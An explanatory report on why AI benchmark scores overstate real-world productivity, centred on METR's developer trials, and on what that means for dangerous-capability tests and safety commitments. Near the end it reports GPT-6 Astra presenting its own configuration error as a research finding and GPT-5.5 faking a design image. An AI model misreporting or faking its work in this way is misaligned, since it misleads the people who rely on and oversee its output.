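# Gaps between AI benchmark scores and real-world productivity, and what they imply about harm

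## What is the argument, and what does it compare?

The gap between AI benchmark scores and real-world productivity is the difference between how well AI models do on standard tests and how much they help people finish actual work. Employers and economists care about it because they want to know what the technology is worth. It also matters for safety, because AI developers use similar tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If benchmarks overstate how much a model helps an office worker, these safety tests may also overstate how much it would help a terrorist.

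By early 2025, the leading AI models had achieved impressive results on coding tests, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted that AI tools would cut the time programmers spent on a task by more than a third. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. They read the result as some evidence that AI is less capable in everyday use than its benchmark scores suggest, but warned against generalizing too far from it. Some people have nevertheless done so, and now also doubt the tests of dangerous abilities.

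### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The November 2025 Asterisk essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* likens benchmarks to exams for AI systems. In SWE-bench, for example, a model is given a bug report from a software project, and automatic tests check whether the model's change fixes the bug.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do, or help with, work that could cause serious harm. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Luca Righetti wrote for METR in February 2026 that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Many dangerous-capability tests are benchmarks on dangerous subjects, so a general weakness in benchmarks would matter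 for them too.

Uplift is the change in a person's results from having AI, compared with the same work without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who study novices on biology tasks, count someone as uplifted if they do better than they would with the internet alone. Malicious uplift is uplift for someone who intends harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

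U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

If 25% of people succeed at a task with AI and 5% succeed without it, U is 5. A value of 1 means that AI made no difference. The 2025 programming result, measured in tasks per hour, gives a U of roughly 0.84. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues think such cases need the closest scrutiny, because the model has turned a person who posed no threat into one who does. The ratio is less informative when success rates are low, so it helps to know the two percentages as well. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% also gives a U of 5, though it adds far fewer successes than a rise from 5% to 25%.

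A randomized controlled trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. In METR's trial, a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The people or tasks without AI help form the control group. People working without AI in these trials usually have ordinary internet access, as they would outside the trial.

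The result is still uncertain because of chance. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The interval around the 19% slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026), so the true slowdown could have been anywhere from trivial to severe. When METR later retested ten of the same programmers, it estimated that AI cut their time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. That interval includes zero, so AI may have made no difference.

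### Four quantities

People arguing about what AI "can do" often conflate a model's benchmark score, a person's performance with the model, end-to-end success in real conditions, and harm in the world. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

Medicine provides the clearest case of a model performing much better alone than people do with its help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be involved and what to do next. Given the full text of the scenarios, three chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group, most of whom used internet search or their own knowledge, did better. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations,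 the user's first message left out some of the information. Users also dropped correct suggestions that the chatbot had made. The models date from 2024 and the participants were not actually ill, so the gap may be a different size for a worried patient using a current model, but the study shows that a model can score almost perfectly on its own without benefiting its users.

End-to-end success means completing a whole piece of work, not only some of its steps. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where they work, and graded the output by the standard they apply to human staff. The best models met 65% of the items on the grading list, but Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. A biology trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025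 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found the same gap between steps and whole tasks in people. Novices with AI tended to get further through individual laboratory procedures, but 5.2% of them finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of novices with only the internet.

Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. Someone with an 80% chance of completing each of five independent steps will finish the whole job about one time in three. But raising the chance at each step to 90% raises the finishing rate to 59%, so modest help at every step can make finishing much more likely.

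Harm depends on much more than skill. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people with strong forecasting records, along with experts in biosecurity and virology, to imagine a future laboratory trial in which AI raised novices' success rate fivefold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that in this scenario the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold increase in skill to slightly more than double the risk. Their estimates are judgments that no experiment can test, and they cover accidents as well as attacks.

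Risk also depends on whether a model will help with harmful requests. *FUSE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separately measures a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to misuse, and the harmfulness of the answers it gives. According to *FUSE* (2026), a knowledge score alone overstates risk because a model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it. The framework does not add the three measures together because they are in different units, so their sum would be meaningless.

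Throughout this debate, scores and uplift are measured in different units. A test score is a percentage of questions answered correctly, while uplift is a comparison between two groups of people. A score can therefore overstate uplift only if someone has said how much uplift they expect from it. People who use these tests for safety decisions usually have such an expectation, often an informal one. They assume, for example, that a model that outscores virologists can do for a novice roughly what a virologist could. The argument is against inferring uplift from scores in this way.

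### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. High benchmark scores have gone with small or negative measured effects on productivity.
2. The causes lie in how tests differ from real work.
3. The same causes operate when the user means harm.
4. So scores on dangerous-capability tests overstate malicious uplift.

The general claim that benchmarks overstate real-world usefulness has wide support. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay "AI as Normal Technology", argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles complex professional work, and that the AI community therefore keeps overestimating the technology's effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that benchmark results often overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice. The argument has the least support when it extends this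 claim from useful work to harmful work.

Premise 1 is a claim about what happened, and field experiments can settle it if they use real work, a control group and a measure of success fixed in advance. Users' own impressions can't settle it, since the programmers in the 2025 trial wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. By early 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, although programmers' reluctance to work without AI had made its newer data hard to trust. Premise 1 therefore applies to particular models and users, and has to be tested again with each generation of models.

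Evidence for premise 2 has to come from comparing tests with work and identifying which differences cause the gap. Becker and colleagues list several candidates: benchmark tasks are typically self-contained, require little background knowledge of the project, and are graded by an algorithm. But the slowdown in their trial may also have a cause unrelated to tests, because the programmers knew their own projects extremely well, which left AI less room to help. If that accounts for much of the slowdown, we can infer little from it about novices, who have far more to gain. Lack of skill with the tool is a separate problem, since practice may fix it.

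The argument depends most on premise 3. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that findings from benign tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones. They point out that a worker uses a system as its designers intended and knows how others will judge the result, while an attacker tries to break the system and hides the method. They add that productivity researchers study the average user, but safety researchers have to consider the most determined one. An average effect of zero across a hundred people would disappoint an employer who had bought them all subscriptions, yet one of those people could still have gained a great deal. Direct evidence on premise 3 is scarce because it would be unethical to have people carry out attacks, so researchers rely on harmless stand-in tasks and records of real attacks.

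Researchers can test the conclusion, 4, without relying on the analogy with office work by measuring scores and uplift in the same dangerous field, and a few have begun to. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues concluded from their laboratory trial that there is a gap between biology benchmarks and real-world usefulness. But Zhang and colleagues found substantial uplift for novices on biology tasks done on a screen, which counts against any simple rule that AI's help disappears once a person is involved. Even if 4 is right, it doesn't establish how much scores overstate uplift. A score that suggests a tenfold uplift when the true figure is threefold is a serious overstatement, but a threefold uplift could still be intolerable.

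### Why the argument matters for safety commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to adopt stated safeguards if a model is found to have a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure consumers cannot easily get such help from it. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

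The "if" needs evidence, but developers can't run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to build and release the weapon. They rely instead on tests that are cheaper and easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but passing doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, which doesn't make a strong case that the risk is either low or high. Companies are making decisions about such thresholds now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model came close to a critical level of ability in cyberattack. If the argument holds, commitments that rely on test scores may impose costly safeguards too early, but if it is wrong and developers believe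 it anyway, the safeguards will come too late.

People who disagree about much else in AI agree that benchmark scores overstate real-world usefulness. The Asterisk essay brought together two groups who agreed on this but disagreed about the size of the gap. One group wrote "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts gradual change, and the other wrote "AI 2027", which predicts a radical transformation within about a decade. People who expect little harm treat the gap as a reason to discount alarming scores, while those who expect much harm cite it as proof that quick benchmark tests no longer work as a safety check. On this second view, developers need slower trials with real people and should prepare safeguards before the results arrive.

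The laboratory trial drew both responses. Righetti, who helped to run it, thinks it points to a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But in the same piece Righetti warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in the world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it well. In this trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them diagnose problems. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for watching experts rather than novices, because uplift for experts matters more and will come sooner.

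## What did the 2025 trial of experienced developers find?

The argument's first premise, that high benchmark scores have come with small or negative effects on productivity, rests largely on METR's 2025 trial. Until then, METR had mostly tested AI on benchmark-style tasks. The trial's lead author told McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that METR now wanted to study tasks as real as possible.

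The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Anthropic models that were among the best available in early 2025. One measure of their ability is METR's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete on its own half the time. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes in February 2026. But even the earlier model could do many hour-long tasks alone, so it seemed likely to save time for an expert whose tasks took an hour or two.

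METR also had early evidence from some of the trial's projects that AI agents, which work through a task without a person's help, could often write the core of a solution when using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. Their work might have passed a test of the core function alone, but someone would still have needed to finish it.

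### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 programmers through its professional networks and by contacting active contributors to popular open-source projects. The projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

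Each programmer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up long ones where possible. The tasks took two hours on average. For each one, the programmer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether to allow AI.

Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed tasks. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise those counts without making anyone more productive, for instance if it writes wordier code or if programmers divide the same work into more tasks. METR largely avoided this problem by having programmers define the tasks first.

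The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. On the AI-allowed tasks, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search files, change them and run commands. METR bought subscriptions and gave the programmers basic training. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI.

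METR paid developers $150 an hour. It decided against bonuses for finished tasks, which might have tempted developers to split up their work or lower their standards. Hourly pay gave them less reason to hurry, but this was true in both conditions.

Programmers submitted finished code to the project for review, usually by another contributor, and then made any changes the reviewer asked for. The outcome in METR's trial was the programmer's total working time before and after review, excluding time spent waiting for the reviewer. Counting the time spent fixing errors the reviewer caught guards against a problem that Lijo (2026) describes in *Counting the Bandages*, where someone who doesn't check AI's work looks fast but leaves errors for others to find.

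### The measure and the result

METR defined the effect of AI as:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

Here E means the average. Suppose tasks take 2 hours on average without AI. If they take 1.5 hours with AI allowed, S is 1.5/2 − 1 = −0.25, a 25% reduction in time. If they take 2.38 hours, S is 0.19, which is the 19% increase METR found (interval 2% to 39%), or about 23 extra minutes on a two-hour task.

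A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%. By chance, though, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. Before METR assigned the conditions, the programmers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. METR adjusted for the difference with a regression, a statistical method that can estimate the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

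log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + ε

AI is 1 if METR allowed AI on the task and 0 otherwise, the forecast is for the task without AI, and ε covers everything the forecast missed. METR compared tasks that the programmers had expected to be equally long, and estimated how much longer they took when AI was allowed. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change S is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecasts did not need to be accurate, because the programmers made them before knowing which tasks they would do with AI, so those who always underestimate would do so in both conditions.

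The regression estimates the change in time on a typical task. An employer may care more about total hours, which depend more on the long tasks. Lijo reanalyzed the public data and found a 24% slowdown when measured by total hours. The tasks took longer by either measure, but anyone quoting the trial should say whether the figure is for a typical task or for total hours.

About three-quarters of the programmers were slower with AI, and the rest were faster. It's harder to say how many tasks AI helped with, because each task was done only once, either with AI or without it. Lijo calculates that the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. Frequent small time savings and a few failures that wasted a lot of time could produce the same average as a small delay on almost every task.

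### What people had expected

The forecasts and the programmers' later estimate were all far from the measured result.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

The 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts knew the trial's design and how much experience the programmers had with AI. METR also offered them money for accurate forecasts. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown.

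The programmers misjudged AI's overall effect, but they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would be useful, as it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time.

This matters for safety as well as for employers, because some people propose to track how much AI is speeding up AI research by asking the researchers. The trial's lead author told McKenzie that its results are a reason to trust such answers less.

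### Why the programmers slowed down

The programmers usually recorded their screens, and METR had people label 143 hours of the recordings in steps of about ten seconds. It analyzed 84 of those hours after removing broken recordings, cases of cheating, and tasks where the recorded and reported times differed too much. When METR allowed AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and they were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

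Newman (2025) notes in *Not So Fast* that the labeled recordings leave out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, partly because short videos were cheaper to label. The recordings may therefore miss much of what went wrong in the worst cases. One participant described wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undoing all the changes and solving it without AI.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, unclear or no evidence for nine, and evidence against six. (A revised version of the paper lists 21 explanations, with ten in the unclear or no evidence group.) They call the analysis speculative because it relies on interviews and on subsets of an already small sample.

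The first explanation the researchers support is overoptimism. The programmers could have stopped using AI if they had noticed it was wasting time, but they thought it was helping, so they may have used it too much.

They also knew their projects extremely well. The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task and on tasks that needed little outside reference material. But AI could help a lot with unfamiliar work. One programmer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project) for the first time thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

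The size and complexity of the projects made the work harder for the AI. One programmer said the AI had made strange changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove. For another, it edited random parts of a file, apparently because the file was so large.

Its output was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of the programmers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Three-quarters said they read every line of it. Even when they rejected a suggestion, they had already spent time writing the prompt, waiting for the answer and reading it.

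The last of the five explanations is tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and find hard to pass on in writing. One programmer knew that an odd-looking line had to stay in the code to keep it compatible with older versions in an unusual case. The AI had no access to this information, and the programmer found such things very hard to explain to it.

These causes would not all affect other users the same way. Familiarity would matter less for a newcomer, but unreliable output might do more harm, since a newcomer is less likely than an expert to notice the mistakes.

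Becker and colleagues found less support for the other 15 explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse of AI because of the trial | Unclear | Some programmers reported it, but the slowdown did not clearly depend on it |
| Unusual choice of tasks | Unclear | The work was normal, but the tasks were smaller than average |
| More ambitious work with AI | Unclear | Programmers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, possibly by chance |
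| Order of tasks | Unclear | Programmers chose the order, but none reported favoring one condition |
| Trading speed for ease | Unclear | Some found AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| Lower-quality first versions | Unclear | Work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, possibly by chance |
| Below-average skill with AI tools | Unclear | There was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor |
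| Waiting for the AI | Unclear | It took about 4% of the time, and programmers disagreed about its importance |
| Poor elicitation (not getting a model's best performance) | Unclear | More computation or better prompts might have helped, but METR did not test this |
| Unfamiliar code editor | Against | Programmers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower |
| Cheating, or too little use of AI | Against | Both were uncommon in the recordings |
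| Unfinished tasks | Against | Programmers who finished all their assigned tasks were still 21% slower |
| Choice of outcome measure | Against | Other measures of time gave similar results |
| Choice of statistical method | Against | Other methods gave similar results |
| Outdated models | Against | Programmers mostly used leading models of the time |

### Objections and replies

The trial had a small sample of sixteen developers. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to calling it a randomized controlled trial, because the same people worked under both conditions, and considers the error bars "made up". But METR randomized tasks rather than people, so the control group is the 110 tasks done without AI. This design is legitimate, and comparing developers with themselves prevents differences in skill from distorting the result.

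Recht's doubts about the error bars are more convincing. METR's main calculation treats every task as a separate piece of evidence, but a programmer who uses AI badly may do so on all their tasks. Allowing for that could widen the confidence interval, and it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero, because its lower end is only 2%. I am therefore cautious about the claim that AI slowed these programmers down, but much more confident that it did not give them the 40% time saving that experts had forecast.

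Another objection is that the programmers were new to the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The software blogger Simon Willison suggested that AI coding tools take much longer to master than most people expect, and that the programmers in the trial were still learning. The one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among programmers with no more experience of their tools than METR's participants had. More than 90% of METR's participants had already prompted AI models, and reviewers had considered prompting the main skill before they knew the result. Rush added that heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it, so a trial of such people could show a larger benefit from AI only because they had become slower on their own.

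METR's data show little sign of quick learning, since leaving out each programmer's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference. But Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire. The trial cannot rule that out, and one fast programmer is not enough evidence to show it.

METR largely agrees with the objection that the projects were unusual. Willison thinks the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code is the most likely explanation, although Rush warned against settling on one. Newman contrasts the trial with a 2024 study in which programmers completed 26% more tasks with older AI tools. That study covered a wider range of projects and less experienced programmers, and the least experienced gained the most. It was also less rigorous, because participants defined their tasks after learning whether they could use AI. The results could therefore differ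 because of the people, the projects or the methods.

The recordings support the programmers' self-reported times. Although the programmers misjudged how much time AI had saved them overall, they logged their hours task by task. On the tasks where METR had both measures, the slowdown was 24% by the programmers' reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review by the end of the trial, so METR filled in an average figure for the remaining work. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even when METR added an extra hour to these tasks in one condition and nothing in the other.

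The programmers also knew when they were working without AI, and might have tried harder then to outperform it. Newman argues that this extra effort should have faded as the novelty wore off, but the results showed no such change. That makes the explanation less likely, though participants in this kind of trial always know whether they are using AI.

### What the trial does not show

Becker and colleagues list four conclusions that their evidence does not support. One is that AI fails to speed up most programmers. Their participants and projects don't represent most software work, so their results are compatible with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also make no claims about work outside software.

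The other two concern what AI might do for the same programmers. Better use of the models available in early 2025 might already have saved them time, for example through more computation (Cursor normally used little for each request), better prompts or extra training of the model on a particular project. The authors also expected that more reliable or faster models could speed up even experts working on large projects they knew well. METR started a second study in August 2025 to see whether that had begun to happen.

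## Has the productivity gap narrowed since 2025?

The gap has probably narrowed for programmers, although METR's second trial ran into trouble because many of them no longer wanted to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. Ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new recruits worked on more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. As before, METR (2026) randomized the tasks that programmers submitted. By this time, many open-source programmers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

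| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 programmers) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning programmers (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new recruits (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

This is a big change for the returning programmers. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it in the first trial and about 82 in the second. But only ten programmers returned, and the two intervals overlap slightly. They had also gained months of practice with AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of better models from that of more skillful use.

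The new recruits' smaller estimated gain is harder to explain, because the first trial had suggested that AI would help more on small, new projects, and some of the recruits worked on those. The difference could be due to chance or to the problem that led METR to distrust both estimates.

### How refusing to work without AI distorts a trial

A trial of AI assistance needs people to do some of their work without AI. During 2025, a growing share of programmers told METR that they would not want to do half their work that way, even when paid $50 an hour for tasks they had chosen themselves. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, and the lower rate probably deterred some people too. The programmers who declined to take part expected the most from AI, and if they were even partly right, the trial lost the people with the largest gains.

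Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. Over all ten tasks, the average time falls from 2 hours to 1.4, a saving of 30%. If the programmer withholds from the study three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the average for the remaining seven falls only to about 1.8 hours, a saving of 11%. Random assignment can't correct this bias, because the programmer removed the tasks before the researchers assigned any.

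Some programmers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they would have to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. This is a worse statistical problem than withholding tasks beforehand, which narrows the range of work studied but keeps the comparison fair. When people drop tasks afterwards, the two conditions no longer contain similar work. If they give up on the tasks that are going slowly, the remaining AI-free tasks look quicker than they should, and AI looks less useful.

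METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It adds that the error is limited because the problem seems to affect only a minority of programmers and tasks, though that minority includes the most active users of AI. The conclusion that the estimates are too low assumes that programmers know roughly where AI helps them, as the first trial suggested they do. The missing tasks would therefore probably have shown a larger benefit than average, even if few of them would have gone ten times faster.

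Other flaws could bias the estimate in either direction. People running several agents at once often worked on an unrelated task while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken. Some people's work also differed in quality between the two conditions, for instance by including more tests or documentation in one of them. METR regards its data as only very weak evidence of how much AI's benefit had grown by early 2026.

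This problem is hard to fix. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Researchers could also assign each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. That would remove the temptation to pick tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Such trials may also keep getting more expensive, because the more AI helps, the more extra work each AI-free task requires.

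### What workers report

Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to give anything up. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

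The two figures differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the time saved looks large, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project.

Suppose someone spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on essential work that would have taken 40 hours without AI, and the other 10 hours on extras that would have taken 80. In 40 hours they have done what would have taken 120, so their speed has tripled. But if the extras are worth only as much to the team as 8 hours of essential work done without AI, the value of the week's output, which is what an employer would notice, has risen from 40 to 48, or 1.2 times.

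Even the value figures may be too high. Looking back, survey respondents estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The two results concern different people and quantities, so both could be right. However, the programmers in that trial overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points, and the survey respondents may have made the same mistake. METR's own staff, who know that finding well, reported the smallest gains of any group.

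METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Another weakness is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The survey is better evidence of the trend in workers' opinions. On the question that asked about several years, they put the current gain at 2 times and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

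### Comparing two models

Another way to avoid refusals is to give every participant AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

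Nobody in this design has to work without AI or can hold back a task. In exchange, it gives up the comparison that premise 1 is about. The pilot measured the ratio between two uplifts:

U(Fable 5) / U(Opus 4.6) ≈ 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

The pilot's results are compatible with Opus 4.6 users working at either 0.8 or 1.5 times the speed of people without AI. Fable 5 users would be about 1.5 times as fast as people without AI in the first case and 2.7 times as fast in the second.

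The result does suggest that improvements from one model to the next can benefit the people using them, which the 2025 trial alone might have left in doubt. But the task was well suited to AI, because a script's running time is an exact score and an AI agent can keep making changes and measuring the result. Much professional work can't be scored this way.

### Work that AI does alone

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work without a human helper. In the October 2026 test, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account, roughly the background information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task.

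The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but their work on every task still had to be revised or rejected. They did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgment. Hong and colleagues found that in one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which a manager who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

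The result slightly understates what AI can do for Epoch, because Hong and colleagues dropped chart-making, which AI could already do, from the test. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates the task. If a test drops tasks as models master them, models will keep failing the tasks that remain, even while staff hand over more of their work to AI.

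In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is the clearest recent evidence that models with top benchmark scores can still fall short of professional standards.

However, Epoch's tests measure automation, and a model can help people a lot without being able to replace them. An employee might turn a draft that meets 65% of the requirements into finished work in half the usual time, or they might spend more time finding its mistakes than the draft saved, as some programmers did in METR's first trial. The grades alone aren't enough to tell which is more common.

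Freelance work shows a similar gap. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges accepted only 3.3% of the work that four earlier AI systems, including Opus 4.6, produced on real freelance projects. Newer systems produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, although GPT-5.5 faked one good-looking picture of its design with an image generator. The Center also built an AI judge tuned to match the human acceptance rate for the earlier systems, but the judge badly overrated two newer ones. An automated grader can therefore exaggerate progress even if it was accurate for the previous generation of models.

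OpenAI reports more success with its own research tasks. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. Their success rate was 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for writing inference code, which runs a trained model.

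A success rate is not a time saving, but simple arithmetic connects the two. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and describing the task and checking the result takes c hours. If a failed attempt is worthless and the person then does the task from scratch, delegating saves time on average only when:

p × T > c

For a three-hour task, an agent with a 46% success rate saves time if describing the task and checking the result take less than about 83 minutes. The limit is 45 minutes at a 25% success rate and about 2 hours 20 minutes at 79%. The same agent can therefore save a researcher time on one kind of work and waste it on another.

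OpenAI's figures may also have the opposite bias to METR's second trial. If researchers mostly give agents tasks they expect the agents to manage, the success rate will be higher than it would be across all research work. Cost matters too, since Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. In its earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), OpenAI cautioned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its measures of agent use, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

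### Research at Anthropic

Company-wide measures of output have the same problem. Anthropic found that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

How much of an overstatement depends on the rest of the job. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argued that the eightfold rise probably still means an uplift of more than 2 for individual researchers. Kwa's model divides a researcher's time into coding and everything else. In the version where the share of time spent coding stays constant, it reduces to:

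U = g^β

Here g is the increase in code produced and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If g is 8 and coding took a third of the time, U is 2. If half of the new code is padding, g is really 4 and U falls to about 1.6. So an eightfold gain in one part of the job can be real and still give a much smaller gain overall.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. This investigation was much more extensive than the small staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which METR (2026) had criticized in May as providing little evidence about risk.

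Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but left out that METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and that it is unclear how far it applies to messier work.

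Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not account for it. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase and other changes supplied 0.2. AI would then have raised the pace of the whole research effort from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7.

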